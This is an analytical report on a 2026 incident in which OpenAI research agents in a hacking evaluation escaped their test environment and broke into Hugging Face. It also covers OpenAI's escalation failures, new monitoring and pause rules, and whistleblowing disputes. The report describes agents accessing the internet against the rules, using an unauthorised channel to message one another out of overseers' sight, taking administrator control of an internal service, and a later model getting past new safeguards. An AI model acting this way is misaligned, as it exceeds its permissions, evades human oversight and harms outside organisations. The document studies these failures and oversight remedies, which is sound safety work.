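Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives, according to the Times article, which Business Standard ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, either to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees told the Times that the company added no security measures.

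"Overruled" describes this better than the headline's "ignored". The employees had a voice, and the executives replied with what looks like their real reason. As far as anyone has reported, the executives broke no rule, because the employees were asking for a stricter one. If the account is right, the executives knew about the concern and had the power to act on it but were unwilling to.

The emails are not public, and the Times gives no exact date for them. OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never intended to release, so the release dates the executives cited can't directly explain why the company tested that model without better monitoring. They may explain why the company had got used to testing that way.

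OpenAI's own findings give the warnings some support. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes as it works, on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding models, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors in its review using what it learned from the incident.

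### Late May: an internal team sees forbidden internet access

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) break the rules by accessing the internet. The team also saw it use an unauthorised channel where agents left messages for one another. OpenAI has not said which team this was or what the team did next.

The team may not have known that it had to tell anyone. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident response plan that OpenAI staff could trigger by raising a concern. But OpenAI's framework covered models it had released and only some of those it used internally, so researchers with an unreleased prototype could reasonably have doubted that it applied to them. OpenAI also acknowledges that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security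 incident. Models often look for shortcuts in training, and the team may have thought this was another example.

That is the most charitable reading. The team might also have kept quiet to avoid interrupting a run, or reported the sighting to someone who did nothing. OpenAI has published nothing that rules out either possibility.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation run

A month later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the unauthorised channel. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

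They had more information than the team in May, but it was incomplete. The agents had taken administrator control of an internal service the day before, and responders apparently didn't discover this until 5 July. The evaluation was also designed to make models attempt hacking, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as planned.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. This merges two episodes that were a month apart and probably involved different people. The late May team may never have had to decide whether to stop anything, whereas the on-call staff in the other episode considered stopping and advised against it.

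It isn't clear whether they could have stopped the evaluation themselves. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else made the decision, but OpenAI doesn't name anyone. Staffing may also have played a part, since fewer senior people are usually at work at weekends. 27 June was a Saturday, and the later alerts on 5 and 19 July came on Sundays.

OpenAI also has not explained why the on-call staff gave this advice. They may have lacked a trigger, meaning a rule that required stopping after a breach of isolation. Or they may have known the breach was serious but been unwilling to stop the test because they expected trouble for delaying it. A weekend pause would have been far less disruptive than a delayed launch, which makes a missing trigger somewhat more likely, but this is a guess because nobody has published the staff's reasons.

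### 5 to 7 July: a partial repair and a restart

On 4 July the compromised service broke down. Responders investigated the next day, discovered that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down. They withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the supplier. On 7 July the company restarted its hacking evaluations. Within about a day the agents were on the internet again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

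Staff were able and willing to act this time, but they fixed the faults they knew about without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says the leaders of the response didn't know that the message channel existed or why it mattered. Yet the team in late May had seen it, and so had the responders on 27 June, eight days earlier.

The company had therefore detected the problem, but the information had not reached the people who needed it. Perhaps no rule required anyone to pass it on, or perhaps someone passed it on and the message got lost.

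OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or what staff had to show first. Fixing the known faults seems to have been enough. A stricter rule would have required evidence that the agents could no longer get out, much as the Challenger launch needed evidence that the boosters were safe. That evidence might have been hard to produce in two days.

### Discovery and shutdown

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI's responders stopped the evaluation only after another alert on 19 July. They connected the two events on 20 July and informed Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

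Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI had closed all known work with the related research models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version. Part of the delay arose because OpenAI decided to shut down more as investigators learned more. But it was also still developing tools to find and halt a particular kind of evaluation across the whole company, so someone who wanted to stop all such tests on 27 June might have found it hard.

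### Unclear rules or overridden warnings

OpenAI attributes part of the failure to weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs. Its planned remedies imply that staff had no agreed triggers for escalation, that it was unclear which teams had to respond, and that nobody had clear authority to stop or restart a run. The technical report says some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while the OpenAI summary published the same day says they "should have".

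In the Times's account, OpenAI's leaders heard warnings and put them aside. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer Chinese-language account of the article, adds that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing and had asked whether the software that managed daily security had weaknesses. Two employees said the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly. Employees also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions.

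Outside researchers had similar complaints. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. In a message channel he shared with the researchers, Stuckey disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Employees who learned of the exchange could have drawn conclusions about how the company responds to bad news, though nobody has reported that they did.

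OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and acts at once on the flaws that outside researchers find. He also said the company recognised it needed to move faster.

Both accounts could be true, because they concern different people. Executives may have turned down a request for more monitoring in the spring, and on-call staff may have lacked a clear rule in June. The two problems would need different remedies. Clearer rules would help an on-call engineer who doesn't know when to stop a test, but they would do little about an executive who understands the risk and prefers to keep to the release date.

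The first decision might also have influenced the later ones. Staff who had seen executives put the schedule first could reasonably expect little support for halting a test. Perceived unfairness, or at least perceived priorities, could have had this effect only if the on-call staff knew about the emails or similar cases. There is no public evidence that they did.

OpenAI could settle much of this from its own records. The on-call log for 27 June should show what reason the staff gave and to whom. If the team filed a report in late May, it would show how far the information got. In August the company was still reviewing the practices behind these decisions.

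Each account also has a bias. OpenAI wrote its report after an investigation involving outside lawyers, and a company that may face legal claims has reason to blame "unclear ownership" rather than say it was warned. The Times relied partly on unnamed employees who were unhappy with the company, and its article, like accident reports, is more likely to include warnings that came true than ones that didn't.

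### What the outside investigators could examine

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and arranged conversations with staff. Their agreement with the company limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains. The following were all out of scope:

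- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the break-in extended
- how well OpenAI investigated it
- whether the planned remedies would be effective

Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, beginning on the day the evaluations restarted. The warnings, the sighting in late May, the advice of 27 June and the repair all came before then. Greenblatt also notes that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was not part of their task.

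The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. So no outsider has published an independent examination of why staff let the tests continue. Such an examination would have required access to the emails, the on-call log and the people involved, and an agreement that let the investigators criticise management.

Comparison with other developers doesn't help much. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which models under evaluation got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic maintained in August that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither article identifies who at Anthropic noticed a problem, whom they told or who decided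 what to do. Anthropic's staff may have handled their incidents better than OpenAI's did, or Anthropic may have published less about them.

### The 30-minute expectation

In August OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a small part in the break-in. The requirement seems close to what the two employees had wanted.

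The monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new expectation reverses the default. Suppose an on-call engineer thinks an alert is 90% likely to be harmless. If she needed a good reason to stop a test, she would probably let it run. Now she should pause it, because 90% is not conclusive. She also has less reason to worry about looking timid, since she is following the company's instructions.

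The expectation might have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders' explanation for the alert was that agents were doing something they shouldn't, so they could hardly have called the alert false. However, it came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute limit only for alerts from its new monitors. The outcome would have depended on whether someone classed the alert as severe.

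Commercial pressure could also shift to the decision about whether an alert is false. Suppose the monitors produce 40 severe alerts a month, and only 2 are real. If the teams can dismiss 30 of the 38 false alerts in time, they will pause work 10 times, 8 of them unnecessarily. At half a day per pause, they lose four days a month to false alarms. After a few months of this, a tired team with a deadline may start calling alerts false on weaker evidence. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone outside the team recheck a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

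The time limit also starts only when a monitor raises an alert, whereas the team in late May saw the behaviour for itself. OpenAI's new protocol also covers behaviour that employees notice, but the company has not published a time limit for responding in those cases.

### Triggers and decision rights

The rest of the protocol addresses the gaps OpenAI found in its escalation norms. It will sort incidents by severity and define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to bypass a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must take part in the response and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

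Requiring a named person to approve a restart matters as much as the right to stop, because that person is more likely to ask what else staff have seen. It is unclear whether anyone approved the restart on 7 July or whether it just happened once the repair was finished.

In August, OpenAI described most of this as work in progress. It published the categories, but not the names or job titles of the people who hold each right, so outsiders can't tell whether an on-call engineer can now stop a test by herself if a research leader objects.

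### The training pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company moved staff to security and alignment work in the meantime. It had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

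The incident was only one reason for the August pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent. The other reason was that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and Fortune notes that OpenAI's framework already committed it to pausing development at that threshold. Executives were therefore partly following a rule they had written earlier, despite the considerable cost.

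The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got past the new safeguards and gained limited access to the internet. 凤凰网 reports that a review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. Escalation rules can't help with a breach until someone detects it. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training and evaluation to offline environments, where the company still found new routes to the internet in its own test attacks.

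The pauses may have influenced staff in a way that no protocol could. The Times reported that employees who asked for more caution in the spring learned that the schedule took priority. By October, they had seen the company stop its most valuable work twice. An on-call engineer now has more reason to expect her managers to accept a halted test. Whether staff see it that way is unknown, and they may attribute the pauses to public embarrassment.

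### The September guidelines on safety cases

On 28 September, a day before the Times article, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in training. 卜 summarises them in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Before starting or continuing a frontier run, the training team has to document why its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are adequate. Another team member then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond to the report.

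Senior leaders review the documents. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of recognising and blocking a dangerous run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

compared with 50% if a majority has to agree. But if all three read the same incomplete documents and feel the same deadline, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the figure falls back towards 50%.

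The dissent report is the closest OpenAI has come to a procedure for handling the two employees' complaint. Someone now has the job of pointing out inadequate monitoring, and the people responsible have to answer in writing. The report's value depends on who writes it. A colleague from the same team knows the work best, but has to get along with the people whose run she is criticising.

The guidelines also hold the senior leader of a run accountable, including in performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives leaders a reason to take warnings seriously, but it could also encourage them to describe an incident as minor, unless reviews penalise concealment more than the incident itself.

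During an investigation, staff should get regular updates and can apply to see the original transcripts, so they can compare management's explanation with the evidence. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them, and it describes full safety cases as a goal.

### Fairness, clarity and discretion

The table sorts the changes by what they mainly do and matches each with the decision in 2026 that it might have altered.

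| Change | Main effect | Decision it might have altered |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on severity | Clarity | Late May, if the team didn't know it had to report |
| Named rights to stop and restart | Clarity | The advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July |
| Pause unless the alert is shown to be false | Less discretion | The advice of 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe |
| Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an alert | No discretion | None, because responders answered the known alerts |
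| Dissent report with a required reply | Fairness, through voice | The refusal to add monitoring |
| A veto for each senior reviewer | More people able to stop a run | The refusal to add monitoring, if a reviewer had agreed with the employees |
| Updates and transcripts for staff | Fairness, through explanation | None directly |

Most of the changes OpenAI made in August clarify rules or limit discretion, which fits its own diagnosis. It made the changes related to fairness a month later, and they apply mainly to training runs, although the two employees had complained about tests.

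OpenAI has since automated more of its response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. For a breach that software can recognise, an automatic stop is probably better than any improvement in staff attitudes, because it doesn't depend on an employee having the courage to act, even on a weekend.

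People still decide what the software checks for, how severe each kind of alert is and when a stopped job may resume. An engineer who thinks the software is checking for the wrong thing has no alert to support her concern, so she is in much the same position as the two employees who sent the emails. She has to persuade an executive to spend time and money on a danger that hasn't yet appeared, and OpenAI has not published any deadline for his answer or any way for her to appeal if he refuses.

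## Speaking up and being disciplined at AI developers

An engineer whose executive refuses to act can drop the matter, try another channel inside the company or talk to someone outside it. Her choice will depend partly on how the company treated the last people who spoke up. OpenAI gave its staff a prominent example in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers believe the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working closely with outside safety groups.

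### How people react after making a report

The Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice* surveyed 612 employees who had used an ethics hotline at five companies, after their cases had closed. It compared how fair each employee thought the process was with how willingly they accepted the result.

Perceived fairness was most strongly related to acceptance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.49, against 0.35 for how favourable people thought the outcome was. Whether investigators had substantiated the report made almost no difference. Fairness mattered about as much to the 45% who knew nothing about the outcome. This finding is useful to companies because confidentiality often prevents investigators from telling people what they did about a report.

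People who reported violence, harassment or discrimination gave the outcome slightly more weight than the process (0.47 against 0.43). An engineer who thinks a model could hurt people may react the same way. A courteous investigation might do little to help her accept a launch she considers dangerous.

The study's evidence on whether people report again is weaker than its title suggests. The researchers combined six questions into one acceptance score, and only one was about how likely people were to report a similar problem in future. Two others were about whether they would appeal or take the matter outside the company, and being willing to do so lowered a person's score. If the engineer thought the review was fair but still meant to take her 9 successes to the board, she would score lower than a colleague who had given up.

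About two-thirds of the respondents were generally unwilling to accept the outcome. Only 39% of that group meant to pursue the matter further inside the company, and 31% would consider going outside. The Ethics Resource Center treats this as a success for the companies but accepts that some people may have given up, which could be the worst result when a concern is about safety.

Having a voice also had no separate relationship with perceived fairness once the researchers accounted for decision quality, respect and trust. But the questions overlapped, because the measure of decision quality included whether investigators had considered the issues people raised. People may care about voice mainly when someone takes account of what they say, as the Australian nursing home results also suggested.

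These respondents differ a lot from the staff of an AI developer. More than half earned under $20,000 a year, and about 84% of the reports concerned personnel decisions, workplace policies such as pay and leave, or conflicts with colleagues. Only 13% of those who first showed interest completed the survey, and dissatisfied people seem to have been more likely to respond.

In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed hotline records from many American companies and found that those with more internal reports tended to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits. This suggests that executives shouldn't take a rising number of concerns as a sign of failure. The researchers did not measure fairness, so their study can't show why staff at some companies report more.

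### The disputes of 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

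Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements. But the threat to take back shares may have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because those who kept quiet would never have tested it. It also applied when an employee who had lost an argument inside the company might have gone public.

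In the same month, Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He complained about the company's priorities and didn't accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule, so a channel for reporting breaches would have been of little use to him.

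Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He was a critic who had already left the company, and he said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all of those who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to do four things:

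- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The signatories got part of what they wanted. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline and a statement of employees' right to report to government agencies. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and promised in its scaling policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. California later required large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The fourth request, the one most closely related to the 2026 dispute, has made the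 least progress.

### What the channels and laws cover

A company's internal reporting channels may not cover every safety concern. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy suits an employee who thinks the company has skipped a required test. It is less clearly meant for an employee who thinks the test measures the wrong thing, because no one has broken the policy. OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about how the company applies its framework as well as report violations, but someone at the company still decides whether a concern has merit.

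The law adds some outside protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI developers' staff, explains the Californian and European rules summarised here.

| Rule | Who can rely on it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff in California responsible for assessing or managing risk | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, or colleagues with authority over the issue |
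| California's general labour law | Any employee in California | A violation of law, including a breach of the developer's published framework | Government agencies, superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Anyone with information from work done for a developer that signed the code | Systemic risks from the developer's models | The competent authorities |
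| The EU's Whistleblowing Directive | Staff with contracts under EU law, since August 2026 | Violations of the EU's AI Act | Internal channels and the authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |

The engineer would probably be safer reporting a broken promise than a danger. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. She might struggle to show that 9 successes in a hacking test amount to a risk of that size. But if the company's published framework sets the limit of 2 in 200 and the company launches anyway, it has broken a promise that California law makes binding, and any employee can report it. So a company that makes its framework vaguer also reduces what its staff can safely report.

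SB 53 also requires some procedural justice. Large developers must let staff responsible for risk report anonymously and must send them monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. Nearly half the people in the hotline survey knew nothing about the outcome of their reports, so the updates could be a real improvement. But a monthly update would come too late for a launch in two days.

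New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, while California allows 15 days for most of them. A shorter deadline helps only if the company knows about the incident. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which may depend on an employee reporting it internally. New York's general labour law already protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

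Developers that signed the EU code must also allow staff to challenge decisions about risk and must remind them of the whistleblower policy every year. These requirements would help staff who don't know the reporting channel exists, but would do less to prevent subtle retaliation, which one interviewee told the AI Whistleblower Initiative they expected if they used such a channel. A manager can stop giving someone interesting work without leaving evidence that it was retaliation.

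American law has a large gap in its protection of whistleblowers who go to outside safety groups. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says California protects whistleblowers when they report internally or to the government, but not when they go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. A good argument for this view is that a private group has no public duty to keep secrets, and anyone could found one.

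The argument for protecting employees who talk to private groups is that these groups often have expertise that a state attorney general's office lacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators alongside protection for whistleblowers. But a safe harbour for evaluators doesn't protect the employees who talk to them, so those employees would still need the company's permission.

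### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that examined the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to building models whose reasoning people can monitor. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

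The company's inquiry reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about how the design of OpenAI's Astra model made its reasoning harder to follow. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into what happened next. In September, security staff summoned the researchers, asked for access to their personal phones and then wanted to read their messages on the private messaging app Signal. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers it had allowed to examine the incident. Some of the chats were set to delete messages after a fixed time.

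The three replied a week later in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article and say they had no reason to leak it, because it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

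The table compares the two accounts using features of a fair disciplinary process.

| Feature | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the rule | They followed the norms of the time, and the company was still writing its policies for the investigation | They broke clear policies, more than once | The wording of those policies |
| Chance to respond | Nobody put one of the rumoured allegations to them | A thorough investigation came first | What investigators asked each of them |
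| Reasons | Brief and spoken, with nothing in writing for Korbak | A pattern of mishandling sensitive information | What information, and who received it |
| Consistency | Their conduct had been normal a month earlier | The reason was not that they had raised concerns | How the company treated others who did the same |
| Appeal | They wrote to the oversight bodies afterwards | It agreed with their recommendations | Whether anyone independent reviewed the decision |

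**Notice.** OpenAI cited "clear policies" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, because a rule against sharing model designs may be clear but still leave open how much an employee may tell an investigator the company has invited in. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, so he could not have avoided every borderline case by keeping quiet. If he shared designs that were unnecessary for the investigation, this uncertainty would matter much less.

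**Chance to respond.** The September meetings gave investigators a chance to hear explanations, but asking someone to unlock a phone doesn't tell them what they are accused of or let them answer it. According to the letter, there were rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody raised the subject with the three. Balesni invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns. If OpenAI relied on the memo, it left out a basic step of a fair hearing. But the memo may have been only office gossip, in which case the failure to raise it isn't evidence about how the investigation was run.

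Each of the three describes being disciplined for a different reason. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she reported within minutes that she had opened the message.

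OpenAI, however, announced the dismissals together and gave one general reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Colleagues therefore could not tell whether the problem was talking to outsiders, deleting messages, opening an email or something else. OpenAI may have had good reasons for saying little, since a precise account could reveal the information it wanted to protect or expose the company to a lawsuit. Even so, it could have told its staff which kinds of conduct had broken which rules.

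**Consistency.** OpenAI had already fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His firing weakens the argument that nobody could have expected to be fired for sharing information outside the company, although the facts of his case are also in dispute.

Judging whether OpenAI enforced its rule consistently would require knowing whether other employees sent similar messages to outsiders and kept their jobs, which nobody outside the company knows. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed an open letter on slowing AI development in July, and there are no reports of a mass dismissal, so holding such views doesn't seem to have been enough to get someone dismissed. But a company could discourage critics without dismissing hundreds of them, by strictly enforcing an ordinary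 rule against a few prominent ones.

Californian employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to do either. The three fired employees addressed their letter to bodies that oversee safety, and they asked for changes to company practice rather than for their jobs back. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company's agreement with the recommendations does not show whether it treated the three fairly.

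An outsider can't tell from this evidence whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers' letter is detailed, but they have reputations to protect. OpenAI has seen evidence that nobody else has, but it faces political and legal pressure and has described that evidence only in general terms. Its process looks weak on giving reasons and allowing appeals, and judging the notice and the hearing would require documents it hasn't published.

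### Why enforcing a rule can silence people who keep to it

OpenAI has strong reasons to enforce its security procedures. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The EU's code also requires developers to protect their models against insiders. A security team can't exempt people for having good intentions, because a spy would claim to have them too, and investigators can't check that claim against messages that have disappeared.

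Enforcement can still discourage people from conversations the company allows. Suppose the engineer wants to ask an approved outside evaluator whether 9 successes are serious. In terms of the earlier inequality, her obligation to ask is 6, there is no penalty for silence, and losing her job would cost her 100. If p is her estimate of the chance that someone will treat the conversation as a breach, she asks only if

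6 > 100p

which means that p has to be below 6%. Under a clear rule she might put it at 1%, so the expected cost is 1 and she asks. After a dismissal that nobody has explained, she might put it at 10%. The expected cost is now 10, and she keeps quiet, although the company has not changed what it permits.

This kind of uncertainty discourages conscientious staff more than thieves. Someone who expects a gain worth 50 from selling a model's design would still go ahead at a 10% risk of a penalty worth 100, because the expected loss is only 10. The company would deter the engineer from asking a question but fail to stop the theft.

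A security team might fairly object to publishing a long list of what staff may share, because precise rules help people who want to come as close as possible to breaking them. But a company can make the procedure clear without such a list. It could name someone who decides within a day whether an employee may share a document, record each decision, and promise not to discipline anyone who described the document honestly and followed the decision. The engineer's risk of being disciplined would then fall close to zero, and the security team would know what had been shared outside the company.

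Korbak and colleagues similarly ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that staff aren't left "guessing where the line is". They also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They may well have heard this from friends at the company, but people who contact a dismissed colleague are probably among the most worried, and the claim supports the researchers' case.

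Some employees may have reacted the opposite way. A researcher who had always been careful with confidential designs might have been relieved that the company enforced the rule, particularly if she thought leaks would lead executives to restrict everyone's access. OpenAI could find out which reaction was more common by comparing the number of concerns staff raised in the three months before 1 October with the number in the three months after, though the other events of that autumn would complicate the comparison.

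Staff who are afraid to talk to outsiders might also become afraid to report problems internally. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety was in the meeting where Korbak learned that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. In the hypothetical company, the engineer has to report her failed test to the head of safety. If staff associate that person with dismissals, they may hesitate to bring bad news, even if that person would welcome it. A company could avoid this by having someone else handle discipline.

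If Wang's account is accurate, she made a mistake, reported it at once and lost her job partly because of it. Under the principle of just culture, promptly reporting an honest error should count in an employee's favour. Colleagues who believe her might not report it if they open the wrong file themselves. OpenAI has alleged more than one violation, so the mistake she reported may not have been the only reason for her dismissal.

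### What happened next

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which is a political judgement, since Californian law probably would not treat them as whistleblowers.

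The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR is among the outside assessors in the pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November. If staff can speak to these assessors without asking permission each time, they will have outsiders they can safely consult.

Altman said in September that he would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

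The timing of the dismissals made OpenAI's position harder to understand, because they came two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company can invite evaluators in and still forbid staff to pass them material informally, so *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers, goes too far in presenting this as plain hypocrisy. But an employee who heard both announcements in one week would have needed an explanation of how they fitted together.

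### Resignations, open letters and surveys

Public protests give some idea of what staff think. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months because of concerns about AI safety. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving them up makes it more likely that he was sincere, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

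Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". His resignation is therefore evidence that someone inside a developer expected commercial pressure to weaken the rules, but not that it already had. He was also only one employee, who had been at the company a short time, and colleagues who disagreed had no reason to announce publicly that they were staying.

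More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter that called for ways to slow the development of the most advanced systems so that safety could catch up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. They are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents, but they aren't a representative sample. At a company with 5,000 employees, 394 would be about 8%. The other 92% might include people who opposed the letter, never saw it, or agreed with it but were afraid to sign.

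The letter also concerned government policy, so whether an employee signed it need not reflect how fair she thought her own company's release reviews were. The signatures show that many staff worry about the pace of development, but they are little evidence of whether those staff would report a failed test.

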